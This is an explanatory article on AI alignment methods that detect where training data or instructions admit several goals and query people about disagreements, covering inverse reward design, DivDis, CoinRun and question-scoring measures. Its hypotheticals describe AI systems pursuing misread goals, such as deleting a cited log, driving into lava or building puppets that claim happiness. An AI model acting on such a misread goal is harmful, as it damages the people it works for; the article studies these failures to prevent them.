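# Asking people where interpretations of a goal disagree

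## When instructions and examples fit more than one goal

People tell a machine what they want by giving it an instruction, showing it labelled examples or scoring its attempts. This information usually fits several goals, because nobody spells out every circumstance in advance. Some methods in machine learning and AI safety therefore keep track of several goals that fit, look for cases where those goals call for different behaviour, and ask a person about those cases. The idea goes back to work in the early 1990s on learning from fewer labels. In the mid-2010s, researchers worried about the safety of advanced AI adopted it to find out where training leaves open what people want.

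The usual illustration is a parable about an army that wants a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights) to spot tanks hidden among trees. Researchers train it on photographs of woods with and without tanks, and it correctly sorts another batch they had held back. But it fails completely on new photographs. All the pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

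This probably never happened. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to the early 1990s, which differ on the decade, the landscape, the number of photographs and what the network detected instead of tanks. Versions in AI safety papers differ too. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, says the tanks were photographed in cloudy weather and the empty woods in sunshine. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) say the network sorted Soviet tanks from American ones. Both papers cite a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, which reverses the weather in Soares's version, doesn't mention Soviet tanks, and calls the story a "legend". The likely origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting at a talk in Los Angeles in the 1960s that the network under discussion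 had merely learned to recognize brightness. Nobody seems to have established whether he was right.

The essay also argues that this exact failure is unlikely now, partly because engineers routinely brighten and darken training images at random, so that brightness stops being a useful cue. That is fair, but the trick works because someone had already thought of brightness and decided that it should not matter. A classifier can still rely on features that nobody thought of. The essay mentions an older type of image classifier that recognised horses by the copyright watermark on their photographs, though a neural network on the same task relied on the horse itself. Taylor and colleagues repeat a story from Tom Dietterich's laboratory, in which a classifier told kinds of bug apart by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides, which varied with the day the staff made the slides.

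The labels on the tank network's photographs could refer to at least three things: tanks, sunny days or bright pictures. Arbital, an online encyclopedia with articles on AI alignment, suggests asking the user, "Which of these possible categories did you mean?" The network could also show her a picture of a tank under a cloudy sky. If she labels it a tank, that rules out sunny days and bright pictures.

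Asking just any question is not enough, though. Arbital describes a learner that has already settled on brightness and shows the user random patches of pixels at middling light levels. The confused user answers that none of them is a tank. From these honest answers, the learner concludes that only very bright pictures contain tanks, so it has made the wrong rule more precise.

### The basic terms

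An *interpretation*, or goal hypothesis, is a goal that fits the instruction, examples or feedback given so far and is specific enough to judge any case by. "The picture's average brightness exceeds a certain value" is specific enough, but "something to do with the light" is not. The *candidate set*, which learning theorists call the version space, contains all the interpretations not yet ruled out.

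A *disagreement point* is a case on which at least two interpretations in the candidate set give different verdicts. The *agreement region* is all the cases on which every interpretation gives the same verdict. A *query* is anything the system asks a person in order to narrow the candidate set: a request for a label, a comparison between two outcomes, or a question in words.

The same thing in symbols: let *H* be the collection of interpretations under consideration, and suppose that a person has given the labels *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ to the cases *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ. If the labels contain no mistakes, the candidate set is

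*V* = { *h* in *H* : *h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for every *i* }.

A case *x* is a disagreement point if *V* contains some *h* and *h*′ with *h*(*x*) ≠ *h*′(*x*). Otherwise *x* belongs to the agreement region.

The held-back photographs did not reveal the problem because they came from the same two days as the training photographs. Each showed either a tank in bright light or an empty wood in dim light, so sorting by "tank" and sorting by "bright" gave the same result every time. The whole test lay inside the agreement region, and a perfect score on it could not favour one interpretation over the other. A single photograph of a tank under cloud would have distinguished them, which no number of extra photographs from those two days could have done.

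### An example: the old experiment logs

Instructions in words leave the same kind of gap. Suppose that a researcher tells a software assistant to "delete the old experiment logs". She might mean any of the following:

- **A:** files in the logs folder that nobody has touched for 30 days.
- **B:** files whose names end in .log, anywhere on the disk, that nobody has touched for 30 days.
- **C:** the logs of finished experiments, whatever their age.
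- **D:** the same files as A, except those that a report cites.

The researcher could sensibly mean any of the four. In reading A, a file's folder determines whether it counts as a log, and in B its name does. In C, "old" means "over and done with". D adds an exception that the researcher may have thought too obvious to mention. Here is what the four readings imply for five files, with age measured in days since anyone last touched the file.

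| File | Description | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 60-day-old .log in the logs folder, experiment finished, uncited | delete | delete | delete | delete |
| f2 | Yesterday's .log in the logs folder, experiment running, uncited | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| f3 | Like f1, but a report cites it | delete | delete | delete | keep |
| f4 | Like f1, but the experiment is still running | delete | delete | keep | delete |
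| f5 | 60-day-old .csv in the logs folder, experiment running, uncited | delete | keep | keep | delete |

The readings agree on files f1 and f2 and disagree on the other three. An assistant that acted on reading A would delete four of the five files, including the one that a report relies on and two that belong to a running experiment. It would have no sign that anything was wrong, because reading A fits the instruction.

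An assistant that asks would go through a loop of five steps:

1. **List interpretations.** The assistant writes down the readings that fit the instruction, here A to D.
2. **Compare verdicts.** It works out what each reading implies for each file and separates the agreed files from the disputed ones.
3. **Ask.** It puts a disputed file to the researcher. Say that it asks whether to delete f5, the .csv file.
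4. **Update.** It drops the readings that gave the other verdict. If she answers "keep", A and D go, and B and C remain.
5. **Act.** It deletes or keeps the files on which the remaining readings agree, and returns to the second step for the rest.

If the answer is "keep", readings B and C still differ over f4, and a second question settles which is right. A more general question, such as "Do you want to delete only logs whose experiments have finished?", would separate C from the other three readings just as a question about f4 does.

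Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares also worked, describes the same loop in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the write-up of a 2016 talk. Her diagram shows four positive and four negative points on a plane, with four different boundaries that each separate them correctly. Some boundaries put a new point on the positive side and others put it on the negative side, so the system asks a human to label it and then updates which boundaries it considers plausible.

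The weak spot is the first step, as f3 shows. Once the researcher has answered "keep" for f5, only B and C are left. Both call for deleting f3, the cited log, so it is now in the agreement region and the assistant will delete it without asking again. But suppose she meant B with D's exception: delete .log files that nobody has touched for 30 days, unless a report cites them. Her answer about f5 was correct, and the assistant drew the correct conclusion from it, but it still deletes the cited log because her actual goal was never on the list. In a talk, Taylor names this as one of the main problems with the approach, because its guarantees need the true hypothesis to be among those the system considers, and realistically it won't be.

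### Doubt about the goal and randomness in the answers

The fourth step is harder because people give inconsistent answers, misread questions and click the wrong button, and some cases are borderline whatever the person means. A system that cannot predict the next answer may therefore be unsure what the person means, or the answer may be unpredictable even when the meaning is clear.

In Taylor's talk, each interpretation assigns each image a probability that a person will label it a cat. Suppose every interpretation in the candidate set assigns a probability of 0.6 to a blurred photograph of a small animal. The person's label would be hard to predict, but it wouldn't help the system tell which interpretation is right, because all of them predicted it equally well.

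Suppose the training images showed only house cats and dogs, and the system is then given a photograph of a wild cat. Under one interpretation ("cats of any kind"), the probability that the person would label it "cat" is 0.95, and under another ("house cats") it is 0.05. If the two interpretations started out equally likely, a single label moves the odds to 19 to 1 in favor of the one it fits. The uncertainty here is about what the person means, and an answer removes most of it.

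A classifier that reports only an average over its interpretations would give 0.6 for the blurred photograph and 0.5 for the wild cat. Because these figures are so close, these methods compare the interpretations with one another instead of relying on overall confidence. Taylor and colleagues note that ordinary neural networks tend to be overconfident, and so give no sign of uncertainty in either case.

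Randomness also means that an answer can make a reading less likely without ruling it out. Suppose the researcher gives the wrong answer about a file one time in ten, and the assistant starts with equal confidence in the four readings. After she answers "keep" for f5, B and C have a combined probability of 0.9, and A and D have a combined probability of 0.1. All four readings remain candidates, and their probabilities can rise or fall with later answers.

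The split between the two kinds of doubt depends on describing the system as choosing among interpretations. Taylor and colleagues mention an alternative, a system that holds one joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions. Such a system is uncertain only about answers. It can still learn about one file from another, because the distribution links them, but no part of it has to correspond to reading A or reading B. Taylor and colleagues add that reasoning with the full distribution would be intractable, so any real version would have to approximate it.

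### From saving labels to finding ambiguities

The loop is older than its use in AI safety. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) train a committee of learners on the same examples, drawing each learner at random from the version space. The algorithm then finds an input that half the committee classifies as positive and half as negative, gets the label from a teacher, and retrains the committee with the new example included. In the log example, that input would be f5. This is an early form of *active learning*, in which the system chooses which cases to have labeled. The aim was to learn a rule from as few queries as possible. Seung and colleagues assumed that some member of the model class matches the teacher exactly and that the teacher makes no mistakes.

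Safety researchers want to use the same methods for a different purpose. They want to build systems that detect when their training data leave a new case badly underdetermined, and that then consult a person, but only when necessary. Taylor and colleagues call this problem *inductive ambiguity identification*, a name they take from a 2014 research agenda by Soares and Benja Fallenstein.

To show why the problem matters for goals in particular, Soares imagines a system that learns what to value from rated examples, with happy people rated high and pointless suffering rated low. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things that say they are happy are valuable, and a powerful system following that rule might build animatronic puppets that say so. One puppet with a low rating in the training data would have excluded the rule, but quite likely nobody would think to include one,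 for the same reason that the log researcher did not mention cited files. So the system has to find what its data leave unclear and ask about it, preferably without asking many questions about irrelevant details such as wind patterns.

Taylor and colleagues also set a stricter standard of success, such as a guarantee of zero significant mistakes after a certain period. A method that is right 95% of the time would not meet it. Much of active learning assumes either a very simple class of hypotheses or future cases that resemble the training data, and they consider both assumptions far too strong. In their example, the Soviets learn that the tank classifier is in use and start disguising their tanks as American ones, so new cases no longer resemble the training data. The nearest existing approach they discuss is the "knows what it knows" framework, whose learners classify a case only when their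 remaining hypotheses agree.

Arbital suggests that active learning and ambiguity identification may not be the same problem. Classical active learning methods assume that the basic idea behind a boundary is correct and look for its exact position. An assistant using such a method might consider reading A with various cut-offs, ask about files 25, 29 and 34 days old, and never ask whether the file type matters. Both assistants would still follow the same five steps, and would differ only in what they put on their lists at the start.

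Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suspects that the problem is more one of motivation than of inductive ability. In a comment on the Arbital entry, he argues that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could work out what was going on in the tank case, since it could predict what a person would say about two rival classifications of a new image. Soares takes a similar view. He grants that a system with a good enough model of people may already have the information it needs to tell that they care more about brains than about breezes, but he thinks it would be hard to design the system to use that information in the right way. If they are right, better models will list readings A to D more easily, but designers will still have to make them ask people about those readings.

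## Building the set of rival interpretations

The four readings of "delete the old experiment logs" were given in advance, but a real system needs a way to produce its candidate interpretations. Researchers have tried writing down a family of possible rewards, training networks to disagree with one another, asking a language model what an instruction could mean, and working out how an old goal might carry over to a new description of the world.

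### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Engineers often specify a robot's task with a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour, and the robot takes the formula literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot should instead treat the formula as evidence about what its designer wants.

In their example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. Her reward favours short routes and penalises grass. It has no sensible value for lava, because her test maps contain none and she never thinks of it. When the robot later meets lava, it may drive straight in. Yet a reward that also penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on all of Alice's maps, so the robot has no evidence that she meant the reward she wrote rather than that one.

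To put this in symbols, describe a route by a list of counts *φ*: how many squares of dirt, grass and lava it crosses, and whether it reaches the target. The reward for a route is a weighted sum of the counts, *w*·*φ*. Let *s* be the weights Alice wrote down, *w* the weights she intended, and *M* the environment she had in mind. Let *φ*(*s*) be the average counts for a robot that follows *s* in *M*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour in *M* that she would actually like:

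*P*(*s* | *w*, *M*) ∝ exp( *β* *w*·*φ*(*s*) )

The number *β* measures her skill. At zero she writes rewards at random, and at high values she nearly always writes one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each intended reward:

*P*(*w* | *s*, *M*) ∝ *P*(*w*) × exp( *β* *w*·*φ*(*s*) ) / *Z*(*w*)

Here *P*(*w*) is the probability of *w* before the robot sees Alice's formula, and *Z*(*w*) is the sum of exp(*β* *w*·*φ*(*s*′)) over every reward *s*′ she might have written. Without *Z*, weights that gave every route a high score would look like a good explanation of anything she wrote.

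Because *M* has no lava, the lava count is zero whatever Alice writes. The weight on lava is multiplied by zero in both the numerator and the denominator, so it doesn't affect the result. The robot learns nothing about lava from her formula, which is correct because she wasn't thinking about lava when she wrote it.

The same rule works for the logs. Suppose the researcher writes a script that applies reading A, though she could as easily have written one for B, C or D. A script's score is the number of files it treats as she wants, and we assume each mistake makes her nine times less likely to write it. If she had only files like f1 and f2 in mind, all four scripts would do the same thing, so each reading keeps its starting probability of 25%. If she was also thinking of a cited log like f3, she would probably have noticed that script A deletes it, so D falls to about 8%, and A, B and C rise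 to about 31% each. D, the reading with the exception, therefore remains plausible when she forgot that reports cite some of the logs, which is when the exception matters.

*Z* is the difficult part to compute, because it requires planning a route for every reward that Alice might have written. One shortcut is to use a random sample of rewards. Another is to treat the behaviour her formula produces as if it were *β* demonstrations by a person, and apply standard methods for inferring a reward from demonstrations.

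Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The robot sampled rewards from its posterior (the probabilities after seeing the formula) and planned for the worst of them. It ran into lava less often than a robot that took the formula literally, even when it had no lava detector and perceived each square only as a list of 50 numbers. All the methods did much worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labelled a lava square as the target.

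A robot that plans for the worst also avoids unfamiliar things its designer would have liked, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to solving this, and later work on Active Inverse Reward Design does so. They also warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the family of rewards includes something close to the true one. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three colours would match Alice's preferences, and the robot would still compute a posterior over rewards that were all wrong.

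### Training models to disagree

A person can easily vary a reward built from four terrain counts by hand, but nobody can write down a family of rules over the pixels of a photograph. The obvious substitute is an ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same labels from different random starting points. The networks differ wherever the labels don't determine the answer.

The members of an ensemble can agree even when they are wrong. Networks tend to use the simplest feature that predicts the labels, and a new random start doesn't change which feature is simplest. A dozen networks trained on the sunny tank photographs might all learn to detect brightness. They would then agree about a tank under cloud, but their agreement would not be evidence that they were right. The same problem could affect ensembles of reward models.

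Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train for disagreement directly. Their method, DivDis, uses one network with several output heads, each of which makes its own predictions. It needs labelled examples and also a set of unlabelled ones from the conditions in which people will use the system. In their illustration, the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, and a cow in the desert is ambiguous. The heads *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ learn by minimising

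Σᵢ *L*fit(*f*ᵢ) + *λ*₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ *L*MI(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ) + *λ*₂ Σᵢ *L*reg(*f*ᵢ)

*L*fit is the usual penalty for wrong predictions on the labelled examples. *L*MI is the mutual information between two heads on the unlabelled examples, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. *L*reg keeps each head's overall proportion of cows and camels near an expected value, so that no head can minimize *L*MI by calling every unlabelled picture a cow. The numbers *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ weight the last two terms.

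Minimising mutual information works better than simply rewarding disagreement, because two heads can disagree on every picture and still rely on the same feature. Take four unlabelled pictures: a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on grass and a camel on sand. A head that classifies by animal and a head that classifies by background agree on two of them and disagree on two. Knowing one head's prediction doesn't help in guessing the other's, so their mutual information is zero. Two heads that both classify by background have a mutual information of one bit, the maximum for a two-way choice. So does a background head paired with a head that always gives the opposite answer, since both use only the background.

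Once the heads differ, DivDis uses a few labels to choose between them. It scores each unlabelled example by the total distance between the heads' predictions, Σᵢ≠ⱼ |*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *f*ⱼ(*x*)|. A person then labels the highest-scoring examples, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most labels right. In most experiments Lee and colleagues used two heads and 16 labels, though a single label was enough in one test.

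The hardest tests used training data in which a misleading feature predicted the label perfectly. In one, the training images showed water birds only against water and land birds only against land. Each method was scored on its accuracy for the combination of bird and background it handled worst. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, and DivDis scored 82.4%. When Lee and colleagues applied the same selection step to the ordinary ensemble, it reached only 36.0%, presumably because both networks had learned much the same rule and using labels to choose between them made little difference. DivDis with four labels also did better than two methods that retrained a network with 128 labels.

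DivDis does less well in some other settings. On the usual version of a data set of celebrity faces, where the misleading feature is only partly reliable, it reached 55.0% accuracy on the worst group. A rival method reached 81.1%, but it needed group labels to tune its settings and fell to 40.6% without them.

Which interpretations DivDis learns depends on the unlabelled examples. If none of them shows a cow on sand, the animal head and the background head make identical predictions, so nothing in the training pushes DivDis to learn both. Stuart Armstrong, of the company Aligned AI, makes a related point in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, using pictures with one handwritten digit above another, always two zeros or two ones. Every curve of every digit predicts the label, so there are hundreds of features, though people see only two, the top digit and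 the bottom digit. If the new pictures include a zero above a one, the useful split is between top and bottom. If they show the left half of one digit joined to the right half of another, a different split is useful.

D-BAT, another method from the same year, also trains models to disagree on unlabelled data. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) confirms that models trained in the ordinary way agree by accident. It reports that without the push to differ, models used only the simplest feature and failed wherever that feature was misleading.

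Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, compared the two methods and found both sensitive to how often the misleading feature is right in the unlabelled data. D-BAT trains a second model to contradict the first on every unlabelled example, so it works best when the feature is always wrong on those examples. DivDis makes the predictions independent, so it works best when the feature is right half the time. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the proportion moved away from its best value. A user who doesn't yet know what the misleading feature is will have trouble checking this proportion.

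The choice of network also affected performance. Using the second-best type instead of the best lowered it by up to 20 points, and the best type depended on the unlabelled data. With one set of unlabelled images, D-BAT reached 89.2% with a simple network and 56.7% with a more elaborate one designed for images. With another set and the same labelled training data, it reached 55.4% with the simple network and 77.0% with the elaborate one.

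Adding more heads didn't help. On the bird photographs, DivDis with a second-best network scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. The theoretical reason Benoit and colleagues give is that a flexible network can fit the labelled data and still label the new cases in any way. With only 20 new cases and two possible labels, there are already more than a million ways to do so. They also prove that a set can contain almost twice as many models as there are new cases, with every pair disagreeing on at least half the cases, and still include no model that beats guessing. Two heads succeed only because networks already tend towards features that people care about. In all these experiments, Benoit and colleagues assumed that someone always picks the best model available, so the losses came from the candidate set and better questions could not have recovered them.

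### Asking a language model for readings

A head of a network is hard to put into words, and a person choosing between two heads sees only their predictions. A language model can write interpretations that people can inspect. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) does this for ambiguous questions. A model extracts clarified versions of a question, and the method groups versions that mean the same. Some variants also prompt the model to estimate how likely each group is to be what the person meant, considering how natural the interpretation is, how likely someone is to intend it, and how well it removes the ambiguity. The last criterion is a strange one to include, because a very precise interpretation can also be very unlikely.

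For the log instruction, suppose an assistant asks a model 20 times what the researcher might mean. Ten of the replies match A, five match B, four match C and one matches D. The assistant can weight each reading by its share of the replies, then add up the weights of the readings under which each file would be deleted. The totals are 55% for f5, 80% for f4 and 95% for f3. The assistant can also group readings by their effect instead of their wording. If no report cited any of the files, A and D would have the same effect and could count as one reading. Lee and colleagues similarly treat two functions as equivalent if they agree on every unlabelled example.

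Sampling can easily miss a rare reading. If the model produces D one time in 20, there is a 36% chance that 20 samples won't contain it. Taking more samples would lower that chance, but it wouldn't help if the model never produces the reading.

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, train models to list the readings of a request in a single response, each with its own answer. Training rewards the model for covering more of the valid answers to ambiguous requests and lowers the reward if it invents alternatives for clear ones. Without that reduction, a model could do well by listing everything it could think of. The training data contain valid answers but no written interpretations, so a reading counts as good if it leads to a valid answer. The trained models covered more valid answers than the baselines, and human judges found that the readings made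 sense and explained the corresponding answers. An assistant trained this way could show the researcher the four readings and the files each would delete, and she could pick one without a separate round of questions.

*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) explains why such a list may still be short. Its example is a question about *The Jungle Book*, which could refer to either of two films. A model with information about both can give two readings, each with an answer. A model with information about only one may give a single answer and show no sign of doubt. The number of readings therefore depends on the model's knowledge as well as on the question, so a user who sees only one reading can't tell whether the question is unambiguous or the model lacks information about another reading.

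### Carrying a goal into a new picture of the world

Sometimes a goal is clear until the system learns something new. Soares imagines programmers who want a machine to make diamond. In their physics, atoms are fundamental, so they label training examples by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They also write a tool that finds the atoms in the machine's model of the world. Then the machine develops a better model that contains only protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool may now find no carbon. If so, every outcome scores the same under the new physics, and the machine acts on whatever small probability it still gives to a world where atoms are fundamental.

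The LessWrong article *ontology identification* describes an idealised agent that can consider only universes built from indivisible atoms. After seeing the results of quantum experiments, the agent concludes that it is watching a simulation run on a gigantic computer made of indivisible atoms. It then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes two obstacles. The programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or they may know this and still be unable to find diamonds in the machine's model.

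The sensible repair is to say that a carbon atom was always an atom with six protons in its nucleus. But "six protons and six neutrons" also fits the old labels if the examples were ordinary diamonds and nobody recorded neutrons. Let *g* be the old goal, which counts diamonds in a world described in atoms, and let *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ be the corresponding translations of the new description back into the old one. Each gives an interpretation, *h*ᵢ(*x*) = *g*(*τ*ᵢ(*x*)), which applies to any case in the new physics. Both interpretations count a diamond made of carbon-12, which has six protons and six neutrons, and exclude a lump of iron. The disagreement point to show the programmers is a diamond made of carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons but forms the same chemical bonds, so it counts under the first translation but not the second.

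The programmers may never have had a view about carbon-14. In that case, their answer decides what the goal is from now on, rather than just reporting what they meant. The LessWrong article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person in the moral sense. Someone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities has partly answered that question, perhaps without noticing. The article also points out that if the machine's concept of a programmer is itself defined in terms of carbon atoms, the machine may no longer be able to identify the programmers it should ask.

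Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for cases where the concepts behind a goal stop working or split when the system's model of the world changes. *Concept extrapolation* means extending such a concept sensibly to the new model. In the AXRP interview, he says a concept sometimes has only one reasonable successor and sometimes several. Temperature, for example, gave rise both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how heat feels.

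Armstrong's main example is an AI trained on videos of happy people. Its goal could be to make people happy or to make videos of happy people. The two goals differ when a person is happy and nobody is filming. The second always fits the training data best, because the data are videos, and an AI that followed it might fill the universe with such videos. Armstrong argues that an AI with a good model of the world would have little trouble inferring the first goal, since real people explain the videos far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter do. If he is right, people could define happiness for an AI largely by pointing at examples. He says he believes this strongly but has not proved it.

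Aligned AI has published a test of its own method in *CoinRun*, a simple video game. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. The agent could have learned either to get the coin or just to go right. On new levels with the coin in random places, it often ran past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

Their alternative agent first looked at 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward. The company's algorithm, ACE, compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. The agent could then show a person two pictures, one scoring highly under each reward, and ask which was right. The agent then trained on the new levels with the chosen reward. A "prudent" version didn't ask and pursued the average of the two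 rewards.

| Agent | New levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of the two rewards | 65.42% |
| Reward chosen by a person | 71.70% |

A single answer added about six points over the average. The comparison with standard training is harder to interpret because the standard agent had no practice on the new levels, so some of the gain may come from practice. The ACE agent also turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent stayed at the wall, which is better evidence that the goal had changed. Still, it missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and a company was testing its own then-unpublished algorithm on one game with two obvious candidates. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues have since published the method in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025). They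 designed it for training data in which the misleading feature is always present.

### If the intended goal is missing

Suppose the researcher wanted to delete only the logs of failed runs, and f1 records a successful one. Readings A to D all call for deleting f1, so the assistant deletes it without asking, no matter how much the file matters to her. Her other answers might reveal a problem. If she answers "keep" for both f3 and f4, no reading fits, because only D keeps f3 and only C keeps f4. But an assistant that allows for mistaken answers could treat one of hers as a mistake and use the reading that fits best. Only a question about f1 would directly expose the error, and a system that asks only about disagreements never asks it. Lee and colleagues note that labelling examples at random is inefficient, because many of the labels go to cases on which the heads already agree. But only those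 labels could reveal a mistake that all the heads share.

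## Choosing which question to ask

An assistant that has listed readings A to D of "delete the old experiment logs" could ask the researcher about f3, f4 or f5, since the readings disagree on all three. It could ask about all of them, but a robot choosing among thousands of possible movements can't ask about each one. Researchers therefore have the system score each possible question and ask the one with the highest score.

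### Predicting the answer

Most scores depend on an *answer model*, which gives the probability of each answer if a particular interpretation is the intended one. In the logs example, a simple answer model gives the person a one-in-ten chance of answering wrongly, whichever file the assistant asks about.

In practice, people make more mistakes when two options are almost equally good. Researchers who ask people to compare two outcomes usually allow for this with the Bradley-Terry model, a form of noisily rational choice. Let *R*ₕ(*x*) be the reward that interpretation *h* gives to outcome *x*. The probability that a person who means *h* picks *x*₁ over *x*₂ is

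*P*(*x*₁ | *h*) = exp( *R*ₕ(*x*₁) ) / [ exp( *R*ₕ(*x*₁) ) + exp( *R*ₕ(*x*₂) ) ]

If the two rewards are equal, Alice picks each outcome half the time. If they differ by 1, she picks the better one 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. Inverse reward design uses the same kind of formula to model how likely she is to write a given reward. The model covers only random mistakes, so a person who misjudges the same kind of case every time will mislead a system that relies on the model.

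### Four ways to score a question

*Vote entropy* treats each reading as a voter. If *n*_q of the *n* readings imply the answer *q* to question *Q*, then

VE(*Q*) = − Σ_q (*n*_q / *n*) log₂(*n*_q / *n*)

This measure is zero when the readings all agree and highest when they split evenly. They split two against two on f5, which gives 1 bit, and three against one on f3 and f4, which gives 0.81 bits each. Seung and colleagues used the same idea when they looked for inputs that divided their committee in half.

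*Information gain* is the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about which reading is right:

IG(*Q*) = *H*(*q*) − Eₕ[ *H*(*q* | *h*) ]

*H*(*q*) is the entropy of the answer, which measures the assistant's uncertainty about what the researcher will say. The other term is the average uncertainty that would remain if the assistant knew which reading she meant. If she never makes mistakes, that term is zero, and with four equally likely readings the information gain equals the vote entropy, which is 1 bit for f5 and 0.81 bits for f3 or f4.

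Now suppose that one answer in ten is wrong. Her answer about f5 is still equally likely to be "keep" or "delete", so *H*(*q*) is 1 bit, but 0.47 bits of that come from her mistakes, which leaves an information gain of 0.53 bits. For f3, she says "keep" with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the entropy is 0.88 bits and the information gain is 0.88 − 0.47 = 0.41 bits. The assistant should still ask about f5 first, but it learns only about half as much from her answer.

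The subtraction gives a low score to cases like the blurred photograph, where the answer is hard to predict under every interpretation. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) note in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that many active-learning systems use *H*(*q*) alone and so choose questions with noisy answers.

*Volume removal* measures how much of the probability spread over the interpretations an answer should eliminate. If *P*(*q*) is the predicted probability of answer *q*, averaged over the interpretations, the score is

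VR(*Q*) = 1 − Σ_q *P*(*q*)²

If answers contain no mistakes, a question about f5 always eliminates half the probability, so it scores 0.5. A question about f3 has a one-in-four chance of eliminating three quarters and a three-in-four chance of eliminating one quarter, so it scores 0.375. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used volume removal to choose pairs of driving manoeuvres for people to compare. In simulated driving, their method found the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively or didn't construct new manoeuvres to ask about.

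*Expected improvement in the decision*, or value of information, measures how much better the system's next action should be once it has the answer. If *U*(*a*) is how good action *a* turns out to be, then

VOI(*Q*) = E_q[ maxₐ E[ *U*(*a*) | *q* ] ] − maxₐ E[ *U*(*a*) ]

This can change the order of the questions. Suppose the researcher makes no mistakes and errors about f4 and f5 carry no penalty, because both files are tiny and easy to replace. Wrongly deleting f3, the cited log, loses 10 points, and keeping it needlessly loses 1. Without asking, the assistant should keep f3, for an expected loss of 0.75 points. Asking about f3 removes this loss, so the question is worth 0.75 points. Asking about f5 is worth 0.5, and asking about f4 is worth 0.25. The best question is now the one about f3, even though asking about f5 would reveal more about what she means. Asking about f4 is worth a third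 as much as asking about f3, although both questions have the same information gain.

For most real systems, nobody can calculate this score. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) define it as the gain in an agent's performance after it learns from the answer. They call it intractable because calculating it means averaging over every possible course of events and working out what the retrained agent would do. They also don't assume that the designers know where people will use the agent. Most methods therefore rely on information gain or something simpler.

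### Questions that a person can't answer

Suppose another file, f6, is just like f5 except that its name and contents are garbled. The researcher can't tell what it is, so she guesses. The four readings split evenly over f6, as they do over f5, but her guess doesn't help us tell which of them she meant. Here are the scores if one answer in ten is wrong for the other files.

| File | Vote entropy | Volume removal | Information gain |
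|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| f3 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| f5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| f6 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

Vote entropy doesn't use the answer model. Volume removal uses it only to compute the average predicted answer, which is 50–50 for both f5 and f6. An assistant using either score would have no reason to ask about f5 rather than f6.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that this is a general fault of volume removal. In its example, a household robot that fetches plates has to learn how fast its owner wants it to move, starting with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. The question that removes the most volume is whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Her answer would cut the range in half, but she can't tell the two speeds apart.

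Bıyık and colleagues also prove that a useless question, one whose options are all identical, gets the highest possible score by this measure. With *K* options, the score can't exceed 1 − 1/*K*, and it reaches that maximum when the options are identical because the person picks each with probability 1/*K*. They attribute volume removal's good results in earlier studies to imperfect searching. The programs that looked for the highest score often stopped at some other question, which happened to be more informative.

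The proposed remedy is to replace volume removal with information gain, which is zero when the options are identical. Information gain takes no more computation, and it needs no separate term for how easy a question is, because the noise expected in the answer to a hard question already lowers that question's information gain.

Another remedy is to let people say that two options are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues add a number *δ* for the smallest difference a person can notice, and change the answer model to

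*P*(*x*₁ | *h*) = 1 / [ 1 + exp( *δ* + *R*ₕ(*x*₂) − *R*ₕ(*x*₁) ) ]

*P*(equal | *h*) = ( exp(2*δ*) − 1 ) × *P*(*x*₁ | *h*) × *P*(*x*₂ | *h*)

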